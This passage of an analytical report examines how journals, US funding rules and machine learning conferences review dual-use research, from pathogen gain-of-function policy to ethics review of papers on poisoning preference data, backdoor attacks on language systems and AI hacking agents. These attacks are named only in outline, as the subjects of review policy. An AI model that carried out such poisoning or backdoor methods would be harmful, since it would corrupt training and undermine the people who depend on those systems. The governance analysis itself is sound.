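| American Society for Microbiology journals, after the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology papers, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust grant applications, to the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust grant applications, 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 |
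| NSABB, 2005–2012 | Not applicable | 6 | 0 |

Neither of the two applications in the Wellcome Trust's later count was funded, but both failed on scientific merit. All six manuscripts that NSABB reviewed were eventually published. The American Society for Microbiology told the National Academies in 2017 that about 0.04% of the manuscripts sent to its journals each year mentioned the agents covered by US policy on dual-use research of concern. It had rejected none solely because of dual-use concerns.

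An online survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries found the same pattern. None had ever refused a paper on biosecurity grounds, although about three-quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider such risks. Only 11 had any experience with biosecurity review, so the answers from the other 116 provide little evidence about what editors do with a dangerous paper.

Many journals were not prepared for dual-use papers. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, only 7.7% of the journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term.

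Review can change a paper without preventing its publication. In 2005, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed a paper modeling a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply after a senior US health official objected. The journal's representatives met with the government, and the journal then published the paper as accepted, with a commentary by the president of the National Academy of Sciences. For papers on more dangerous viruses, journals usually asked for more detail about laboratory safety and often added an editorial about the benefits, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function*.

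In at least one case, a journal has published papers with sensitive details withheld. In 2013, researchers at California's health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. After consulting federal agencies, they decided to withhold its genetic sequence until an antitoxin was available. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must release such data and published their two papers without the sequence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, knew of no earlier life-science paper that had omitted information for security reasons. In 2015, editors at the American Society for Microbiology still knew of no other case.

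The fear behind that decision was mistaken, because later work showed that available antitoxins could block the toxin. Withholding information was also more straightforward in that case than with the bird flu papers. The researchers themselves wanted to withhold the information, which was a single sequence, and everyone knew what would have to happen before its release. With H5N1, the outside board had to persuade the researchers, other scientists could probably work out the missing details, and nobody had agreed when to release them.

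The editors may not have known about every case. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* states that editors have persuaded authors to remove or modify details "on several occasions". Those occasions may include smaller changes than the microbiologists counted, or changes that the journals never announced. Either way, the figures for outright refusals understate how often review has altered a paper.

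### Publishers and preprints since 2025

On 30 September 2025, WHO brought together major journal publishers, editors and a publisher of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports that some journals ask authors to declare risks, and some send difficult papers to specialists or more senior staff. The participants said that definitions of dual-use research differ and that authors can publish elsewhere. They called for more consistent assessments, more expertise in new fields such as artificial intelligence, and better control of sensitive data and code.

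Preprints make a journal's refusal less effective, because a paper may already be public when it reaches the editor. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much sensitive material is on bioRxiv, a large preprint server for biology. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous biological agents, certain laboratory techniques and terms from biosecurity policy. The search matched 2,361 papers (4.5%), and they selected the 1,000 most recent.

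A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five covered practical details such as how to obtain or modify an agent. The researchers ran the model three times on each paper and flagged those that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, including 114 on the dual-use criteria and 142 on the pandemic criteria, with some flagged on both.

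If the 1,000 papers were typical of the 2,361, the model would have flagged about 1% of the whole collection, or about 0.5% on the dual-use criteria alone. The Nature group's editors flagged about 0.04% of biology submissions. The model's rate on the dual-use criteria is about 13 times as high, but the two figures measure different things, because editors decide whether a full manuscript needs a security review, while the model checked a summary for signs of sensitive subject matter.

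One preprint the model flagged was about how bat coronaviruses might spread to other species, a normal public health question. Sharma and colleagues did not have people check the results on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 would worry a specialist. They also did not examine the methods sections, which usually contain the details a journal might want to withhold.

The scores also depend heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the selected papers an average score of 1.16 across all criteria, while a second model gave them 0.19 and would probably have flagged far fewer at the same threshold of 3. GPT-4.1's agreement with itself fell short of the usual reliability standard on all 17 criteria and met a looser standard for exploratory work on only eight. The breakdown by type of risk is also hard to trust because the paper labels the fourth dual-use criterion as a change in host range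 in one place and as easier transmission in another.

The method did separate papers by broad subject. A random sample of 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had excluded scored almost zero on average, as did 500 papers from a server that mostly covers other sciences. Sharma and colleagues could therefore use the method to choose papers for human review, but not to count dangerous publications.

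### Is review toothless, or do few papers need it?

Journals might refuse so few papers because review is too weak to stop dangerous ones, or because dangerous papers are rare. The refusal rate would be close to zero in either case, so we cannot tell from the rate alone which explanation is right. The number of flagged papers is also small. Even if each of the Nature group's 28 flagged papers had a 10% chance of refusal, there would be about a 5% chance that none were refused.

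There is good evidence that most papers do not need this kind of review. Very few of the American Society for Microbiology's manuscripts mention the agents that US policy covers, even though its journals specialise in microbes. Some researchers also act before an editor sees their work. Rappert cites a 2007 survey in which nearly one in six life scientists had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, though, and people who were worried may have been more likely to answer.

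The lack of attacks is weaker evidence, because attacks were already rare before journals adopted any policy, and someone could misuse a published method many years later. In 2017, the National Academies found no public reports of a serious biosecurity incident in the United States since the anthrax letters of 2001.

The evidence that review misses papers is also substantial. Rappert points out that US spending on biodefence research rose by billions of dollars after 2001. Much of this money went to the kind of work that reviewers should flag, yet reviewers still rarely flagged papers. Many scientists do not know that their work could raise concerns. Reviewers also usually consider each paper separately, so a paper that adds a small step to earlier work can seem harmless even if the whole line of research is dangerous. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) conclude in *A New Synthesis for Dual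 Use Research of Concern* that the dual-use category has failed to clearly mark out the research that might need more scrutiny.

Several sets of reviewers noticed the danger in the bird flu papers in time, which counts against the idea that reviewers simply overlook danger. The board then wanted to withhold the details from the public but share them with people who needed them, and no system existed for doing so. It asked for one in December 2011 and again in March 2012. In the United States, the First Amendment also strongly limits the government's power to suppress results from research it did not fund.

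Rappert argues that reviewers also usually assume research will bring benefits but expect evidence for any risk, which is hard to produce when nobody knows who might misuse a paper or when. By the time a journal receives a manuscript, its authors have spent years on the work and need the publication for their careers. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that the best-known disputes since 2005, including those over the 1918 virus, H5N1 and the synthesis of horsepox, ended in publication.

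The low refusal rate therefore seems to have two causes. Most submissions pose no special risk, so journals are right not to refuse them. A few do pose a special risk, and editors can ask for changes to these or delay publication, but they have had little success in withholding a result that its authors want to publish. That is a reason to doubt that publication review can be the main safeguard, though it can still improve a paper or give defenders time to prepare.

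Better records would make this judgement firmer. The National Academies noted in 2017 that nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors modify or reject because of dual-use concerns. In a recent commentary, Resnik calls for transparency about how journals review such research. Journals could also give the same sample of manuscripts to their editors and to independent security specialists, and compare which papers each group flags. If the specialists flagged many more, and could explain how someone might misuse them, the main problem would be that editors miss risky papers. If both groups flagged roughly the same few, journals would do better to work on sharing sensitive details safely.

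## United States review of pathogen research before funding, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, the US government has tried to address the risks of pathogen research when researchers apply for funding and during their experiments, before a paper reaches a journal. It has changed its rules several times.

| Rules | Research they covered | Who reviewed it | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | Seven types of experiment on 15 agents and toxins | The researcher's institution and the funding agency | Require a plan to reduce the risk |
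| Funding pause, 2014–2017 | Work expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease | NIH, which identified the projects | Withhold money |
| P3CO framework, 2017 | Work on pathogens enhanced in ways that could cause a pandemic | A group inside the health department | Recommend funding, changes or refusal |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and the agency, plus the department for the riskiest work | Little, because an executive order overtook the policy |
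| 2026 policy | Work on any biological agent that could lead to one of seven outcomes | The institution and a single federal body | Recommend, though agencies must refuse anything that meets the definition |

All of these rules are conditions of federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that the private sector does a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The separate law that set up the Federal Select Agent Program also covers private laboratories. Anyone who holds certain highly dangerous agents must register and submit to inspections, whoever pays for the work.

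### Two lists and a pause

The DURC policies covered a project only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and was one of seven listed types of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful or a vaccine less effective. The 2012 policy set out the duties of funding agencies, and the 2014 policy added those of research institutions.

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes the procedure. The researcher identified work that might qualify. The institution then assessed the risk and wrote a plan to reduce it, which the funding agency had to approve. Agencies also sent the White House a list of these projects twice a year.

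A list of agents is easy to check but hard to keep current. All 15 agents were also on the select agent list, and by January 2023 the government had still not added the virus that causes COVID-19 to either list. Officials told GAO that listing it would have burdened clinics and testing laboratories with inspections and paperwork during the pandemic, and that the law let them waive those requirements for at most 60 days. In 2021 they did list certain laboratory hybrids that combine that virus with the original SARS virus.

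In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for work that researchers expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects. The pause followed the bird flu experiments and two laboratory safety lapses that summer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had accidentally sent live anthrax to another laboratory, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room.

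In 2016, during the pause, the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) concluded that only a small subset of "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait, needed extra review. Two influenza projects caught in the pause, which NIH had first funded in 2013, did not get approval to continue until 2018.

### The 2017 framework and its four projects

The White House recommended in January 2017 that departments set up their own pre-funding reviews for this subset. Only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, did so. Its framework is usually called P3CO, short for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight.

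HHS defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. An enhanced one was a pathogen that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent. The framework excluded naturally occurring pathogens, surveillance work such as sampling and sequencing, and vaccine production.

A funding agency had to refer a proposal to a group of HHS officials if the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The group then applied eight criteria. These required, among other things, that the benefits justify the risks, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the researchers be able to run the project safely and communicate the results responsibly. The agency did not have to follow the group's recommendation.

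The group could review only what an agency referred, so the framework depended heavily on how agencies interpreted the phrase "reasonably anticipated". GAO found in 2023 that HHS had never defined it. One expert told the auditors that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but the NIH institute that funds most of this work had told its staff, in its own written guidance, to refer doubtful cases.

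The wording of the rules can determine whether an experiment is reviewed, as a dispute over research in Wuhan shows. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology used NIH money to give a bat coronavirus spike proteins from eight others, and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. Spike proteins help a virus attach to its host. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics argue that both the 2014 pause and P3CO should have covered the experiment. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change did not make it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither set of rules applied, so the departmental group did not review the experiment.

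HHS also kept the group's membership secret because, officials said, staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The threats were a good reason to withhold names, but HHS did not publish the members' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria. GAO therefore could not judge whether the group had the right expertise.

By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects for review, or about one every two years, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed three of them, or removed parts, to make them acceptable for funding. HHS did not fund the fourth. The first three all concerned influenza, and two had been waiting since the pause. In the third case, the review group would have accepted the original plan with extra precautions, but NIH funded the work only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve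 an enhanced pathogen.

All four projects either lost their funding or were changed, whereas journals have flagged papers but almost never refused one. Reviewers had more influence before funding because the researchers had not yet done the work and still needed the money. But four cases are too few to estimate a refusal rate, and NIH had already selected them as the riskiest.

For comparison, NIH told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list. Most of these would not have been candidates for P3CO review, because research can use a listed agent without enhancing it. The yearly figures may include the same long project more than once, so they cannot be added up to give a total.

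### The policy that lasted until the day before it began

In May 2024, the White House announced a policy to merge the DURC and P3CO rules. Its first category covered risky experiments on any select agent, not just the original 15. Its second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and required only that they be likely to cause moderate to severe disease, rather than be "highly virulent." The second category also included experiments that help a pathogen evade existing immunity, whatever the starting pathogen. Institutions and funding agencies would review both categories, and departments would also review the second.

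The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. Two days later, NIH rescinded its instructions for the policy and stopped accepting new applications for the research concerned (*Implementation Update*, 2025). Institutions had already drawn up procedures for the policy, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no other agency had told its grant holders what to do by 9 May.

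On 18 June, NIH (2025) announced that it would terminate or suspend projects that met the order's definition, with no exceptions. It gave grant holders until 30 June to look for any such work that NIH had missed. It is unclear how many projects stopped, as GAO's report seven months later describes the suspension but gives no figure.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

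- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules
- disrupting immunity to the agent or making a vaccine against it less effective
- making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
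- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These seven effects are nearly the same as those in the DURC policies. The main change is that the new policy has no list of agents. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the policy, as issued, applies to all biological agents used in life sciences research. It therefore covers new pathogens that the list missed, but researchers can no longer rule out most projects by checking a list.

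The condition about consequences is meant to limit which research the policy covers. The policy's examples include a surge of hospital admissions and the loss of trade in an important farm commodity. An "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm, can also count. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to drugs, vaccines or other medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

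A second class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after a federal review body has checked that it does not meet the definition of the prohibited class.

Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This partly answers GAO's complaint about the old framework. But the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates prohibited work from work that can go to review. If experts put the chance that an experiment will make a virus more transmissible at 5%, one agency could treat the project as prohibited and another could send it to the review body.

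The policy also prohibits federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", or with foreign institutions and individuals that the government lists as of concern. Work in other countries must meet US oversight standards.

### From application to audit

Suppose a university team wants to study how a cattle virus responds to a new antiviral drug, and thinks resistant strains might appear. Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. Since this project might meet one, she must also assess its risks and benefits with her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who understand the science and have no conflict of interest. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

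If the agency wants to fund the project, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to prevent prohibited work, for example by changing the experiment, and not just make it safer. The agency sends everything to the federal review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. For public health or agricultural emergencies and critical national security work, the target is 30 days.

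If the project goes ahead, the committee must check it at least once a year. A researcher who finds that her work may have crossed into the prohibited class must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

The federal review body will serve every agency, so in theory it can prevent the inconsistency that GAO feared. It will include experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It has to provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations. Funding agencies will set it up and officials will sit on it, although the policy calls it an "independent third-party" body. Like the P3CO group, it makes recommendations and leaves the funding decision to the agency. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress in 2025, would go further by creating a separate board whose vote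 decides whether an agency may fund a project.

Most researchers will attest that their work falls outside the definitions. The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but it could comply without auditing any. Even at the maximum rate, if a researcher made one false attestation a year for three years, there would be a 42% chance that none of them would be audited.

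The penalties are severe enough to matter even when detection is unlikely. An agency can revoke current funding and bar the researcher or the whole institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Someone who fails to recognise and report dangerous work that arose unexpectedly can face the same penalties. A cautious university therefore has a strong reason to declare doubtful projects or discourage them. If many universities declare them, the review body may spend its 90 days on many harmless proposals.

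Institutions that take federal money must also look for risky work funded by other sources and report it once a year. Those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, but not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The government concedes that stopping all such research would require a new law.

### Computer models and scientific papers

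The White House's high-risk life sciences policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

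This exemption makes sense if making the virus is the hard and dangerous part, but less sense if a malicious reader mainly lacks a good design. Research on reward manipulation is entirely computational, so a rule of this kind, which begins to apply only at a laboratory step, would never cover it.

The policy is even less strict with journals. Editors who receive a manuscript about potential dangerous gain-of-function research "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review. The government has more control over the people it funds. A risk plan can require a researcher to warn a publisher before submitting a paper, and the agency can make following the plan a condition of the grant. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy does not explain how this applies to scientific papers.

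### Where the policy stands in December 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. As of early December, there is no clear public sign that agencies have met either deadline. Another passage gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their implementing guidance, so some may regard that date as the real deadline. Institutions have until the same day to set up their committees.

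The delay prolongs the 2025 suspension, which remains in force until the guidance and the review body are both in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, says that flagged projects can then go through the new process. An undated NIH web page, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, still lists them as paused. Some researchers have therefore been waiting for about a year and a half without a body that could clear their work.

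NIH published a draft policy on laboratory safety in August, but it is a separate project and does not supply the missing guidance. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend its existing rules on genetically engineered material to all biohazards and to cut paperwork for low-risk research.

### The case for the policy and the case against it

The government mainly argues that the possible benefits of some experiments do not justify the risks, wherever the experiments take place. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from the HHS agency that coordinated the P3CO reviews, adds that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with a single clear standard. The agency expects this to make researchers, institutions and funders accountable and to restore public trust. A government editorial, VOA's *U.S. Ends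 Gain of Function Research*, warns that such research could threaten lives, strain health systems and weaken the economy and national security.

Scientists who dispute the policy mostly object to its breadth. The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) said that shutting down research in such broadly defined categories would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, saw the policy as a step towards holding other countries to US standards. But in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he said he would rather spend money at home on safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful work. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would not stop someone from misusing a published result.

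Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suspects that the policy is deliberately broad and meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The drafters' intent is unclear from the text alone. The policy explicitly allows work on essential medical products, which counts against an intent to discourage all such research, but a university worried about a five-year ban may drop permitted projects anyway.

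Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long wanted stricter controls on this research, so his doubts are harder to attribute to professional self-interest. He told the same outlet's source that the ways agencies might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". That is plausible because the policy does not define "substantial risk". The missing definition also weakens the government's claim to have produced a single clear standard, at least until the guidance appears.

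This dispute stems from a disagreement about what the research has achieved. For its 2026 report, GAO reviewed 11 publications and a set of biosecurity reports, and interviewed eight experts. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of them considered the advances only incremental. Five of the sources GAO reviewed cited the 2012 bird flu experiments as an example.

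The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said it had helped scientists quickly grow the COVID-19 virus in cell culture to test a vaccine. A critic replied that companies develop countermeasures against diseases found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. GAO deliberately chose some of the experts to represent opposing views, so the split shows that the question remains open, but not how common each view is among experts. In 2023, GAO had written that this type of research led to influenza vaccines.

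There was much more agreement that the research can be dangerous. Yet the publications and seven of the eight experts identified no outbreak or illness that had definitively resulted from it. The eighth expert believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Another expert thought a laboratory accident was possible but considered other explanations plausible too.

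This evidence supports close review of a small number of projects more strongly than it supports banning a whole category of research before agencies have settled what the category includes.

### Harms prevented and work never done

Nobody can count the pandemics these rules prevented. The absence of a confirmed disaster doesn't show whether oversight worked, because it would be likely even if oversight had done nothing. Suppose 20 risky projects were running at any time, about as many as NIH identified in 2014, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic in a given year. The chance of getting through 14 years without a pandemic from these projects would still be about 76%, even though most people would consider the expected rate of one every 50 years intolerable.

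Smaller accidents and near misses are more common, so records of them would provide more evidence, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects these records. Some institutions must report incidents to NIH or another agency, depending on the biological agent and the funding. Other incidents are recorded only in the institution's own files.

How much research was lost is just as hard to measure. When the NIH institute that handled most P3CO cases thought a proposal needed departmental review, it also gave the researchers the option to remove or change the work in question, or to submit a new proposal. The count of four leaves out the cases in which they did so. HHS has not published how many referred proposals researchers withdrew. The framework may therefore have made many projects safer or driven away useful ones, and the public figures would be the same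 either way.

Other projects may have moved to private funding or to another country. The Congressional Research Service warns that tighter limits could encourage such moves, which would reduce the number of risky projects the federal government funds without necessarily reducing the risk.

GAO found that HHS agencies had told the White House about the risks they found in dual-use projects and the steps they took to reduce them, but had not told the public. FDA officials said they had never refused to fund or approve pathogen research because of its risks. GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the precautions it required and the number of projects it supported. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised more openness once the new policy was in place. GAO's 2023 recommendations, including one to define "reasonably anticipated", were still outstanding in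 December 2025.

The new review body's annual reports should at least show what it recommends. They would be more useful if they also counted the proposals that researchers changed or withdrew before a decision. Even then, they would miss projects that researchers never proposed because the review looked too slow or the penalties too frightening. The government would have to ask researchers about those, preferably before the guidance takes effect and again a few years later.

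## What machine learning conferences and authors do before publication

The US rules on pathogens do not cover research on reward manipulation. The first outsiders formally required to consider the risks of such a paper are usually the reviewers at a machine learning conference, and its authors may already have posted it online by the time the reviewers read it.

### From preprint to conference

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. Two of the largest are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its *Main Track Handbook* that posting a preprint under their own names will not lead to rejection. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, so NeurIPS tells them not to look for preprints, but it accepts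 that they will come across some.

Suppose a team finds a cheap way to poison preference data, posts a preprint on 1 March 2026, and then submits the paper to NeurIPS, where a reviewer flags it as an ethical concern. NeurIPS (2026) set the main period for ethics review at 6 to 20 July in its *Call for Ethics Reviewers*. The method would therefore have been public for four months before an ethics reviewer saw it.

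If NeurIPS rejects the paper, the preprint stays online. The authors can also display the paper, marked as rejected, on the conference's public review site. The rule allowing this has no exception for papers rejected on ethical grounds.

A machine learning conference can ask for changes to a risky paper or refuse to endorse it, but it cannot keep a method secret after the authors have posted it. Outside reviewers had a better chance of keeping the methods in the bird flu papers secret, because the details were still unpublished when the US government asked for advice.

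### What the rules ask of authors

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering harms as well as benefits. It replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. The checklist is still compulsory in 2026 and covers reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society, among other topics. Authors no longer need a section on broader impacts, but NeurIPS still expects them to consider possible harm.

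Answering "no" to a checklist question is usually not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about risks. Authors can therefore admit that others could misuse a method with little risk to their submission, but the admission does not commit them to doing anything about it.

Under the conference's code of ethics, researchers should also consider whether applications of their work could create security weaknesses and, if so, take concrete steps to recommend or build protections. Authors who expose a weakness in a system should follow the owner's disclosure procedure. If they release a model that others could easily misuse, they should control its use, for example by requiring users to accept a code of conduct.

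NeurIPS also expects every paper to provide enough information for others to reproduce its results. For a paper on an attack, this can conflict with the duty to limit harm, and the NeurIPS code of ethics does not rank one above the other. Life-science editors committed to both reproducibility and limiting harm in 2003, and they did not resolve the conflict either.

ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or applications, and must explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce those risks but does not require it. They do not have to deal comprehensively with risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways".

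This leeway applies more clearly to some research on reward manipulation than to the rest. A paper on how an owner can teach an agent a target policy might qualify, since hostile use is only one of many possible applications. When a paper presents the same calculation as an attack, hostile use is hardly unforeseeable. The rule could therefore require more discussion in the second paper even if both helped an attacker equally.

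### What happens when someone flags a paper

| Question | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Who can flag a paper? | Reviewers, and the area chairs who supervise them | Not specified |
| Who examines it? | Ethics reviewers, who advise the ordinary reviewers | An ethics review process, except that cases of misconduct go to the program chairs |
| Can an ethics reviewer reject it? | No | Not specified |
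| Can the conference reject it on ethical grounds? | Yes, in extreme cases, by decision of the program chairs | Not specified |

At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers comment on the risks of flagged papers and suggest changes. Each reviewer takes up to five papers. The authors can reply, and the ordinary reviewers and area chair take the comments into account. A flag alone cannot block a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good its science is. NeurIPS describes such rejections as rare and reserves them for gross violations of its code. In past cases, the organisers gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

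Ethics can also affect a paper's chances of acceptance even if no one flags it. Reviewers score papers from 1 to 6, and the two highest scores require that a paper have no unaddressed ethical considerations.

NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This policy protects authors from suspicion over a concern that turns out to be unfounded, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how reviewers treat papers on attacks. NeurIPS could solve this problem by publishing yearly totals, by subject, of the papers that reviewers flagged, authors changed and chairs rejected.

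A reviewer at ICML would also have trouble choosing a flag for a reward-poisoning paper. None of ICML's six categories specifically covers methods for attacking other people's systems. The closest are "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", which ICML illustrates with weapons, and "Privacy and Security", which it illustrates with personal data.

Computer security conferences have stricter rules. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared the 2026 requirements of six and found that all reserve the right to reject a paper that does not meet their ethics requirements. Two, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, require an ethics section in every paper. USENIX Security also asks authors to weigh the harms, explain why they went ahead, and list either their safeguards or the risks they have left in place. A reward-poisoning paper could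 therefore face quite different demands depending on where its authors submit it.

*[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) traces the security field's recent attention to ethics partly to one study. Researchers tested whether they could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software by experimenting on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without its developers' consent. On advice received during peer review, they consulted their university's ethics board, which decided that the work did not involve human subjects. An IEEE symposium accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after an outcry.

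University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research. Most studies of reward manipulation use simulated agents or copies of models, so a board would usually have no reason to review them. An exception might be a study that recruited people to supply false preference data.

### Journal policies in the two fields

Hurst and Bobier (2025), in *Applied Biosafety*, compared the editorial policies of top journals in the life sciences and AI, using rankings from Google Scholar Metrics and Scimago. About half of the life-science journals had a policy on dual-use research, compared with 22% of the AI journals.

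The life sciences figure is much higher than the 7.7% that Resnik and colleagues found in the earlier survey described in *One Study, Two Paths*. That does not prove that policies have spread, because Resnik's team sampled journals at random, and leading journals may always have been more likely to have a policy.

The gap between the two fields also matters less than it seems, because Hurst and Bobier's figures are for journals and an AI researcher with a new attack is likely to send it to a conference. NeurIPS has rules on misuse and disclosure, though it has no policy modelled on dual-use biology.

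A policy may also require very little. The life-science journal *Environmental Health Perspectives* began checking papers for dual-use potential in 2009. In 2010, it added a statement to its instructions for authors that the editors would seek extra expert advice if a manuscript worried them.

Policies written with biology in mind may not fit AI research. Under Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern* policy, authors should disclose whether any regulations treat their study as dual-use research of concern. If so, the manuscript should name the authority that approved the work and give a reference number. The policy is not limited to biological, nuclear and chemical threats, so it could cover reward poisoning. But no authority is responsible for approving such research, so authors would have no approval to report.

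### What authors report doing

Three groups of researchers have checked what authors actually write about ethics and disclosure.

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking or defending language-processing systems. They searched the field's main archive for terms such as "backdoor" and "adversarial", and chose 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They looked for an ethics section in each paper. If a paper had none, they checked the introduction, conclusion and other likely places, then searched the whole text for words such as "ethics".

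Happe and Cito studied 54 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, that present AI agents built to break into computer systems. They took 35 from a database of published research and 19 from papers that cite two early studies in the field. Happe coded each paper on eleven points and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers separately, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

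Sri Ramulu and colleagues covered all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Three people coded the first 30 papers together, then two continued in batches, meeting regularly to settle doubts. After 460 papers, they divided the rest between individual coders, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total.

| Survey | Papers | Papers with some discussion of ethics | Papers that mention disclosing a vulnerability to those affected |
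|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 80 | 39 (49%) | 0 |
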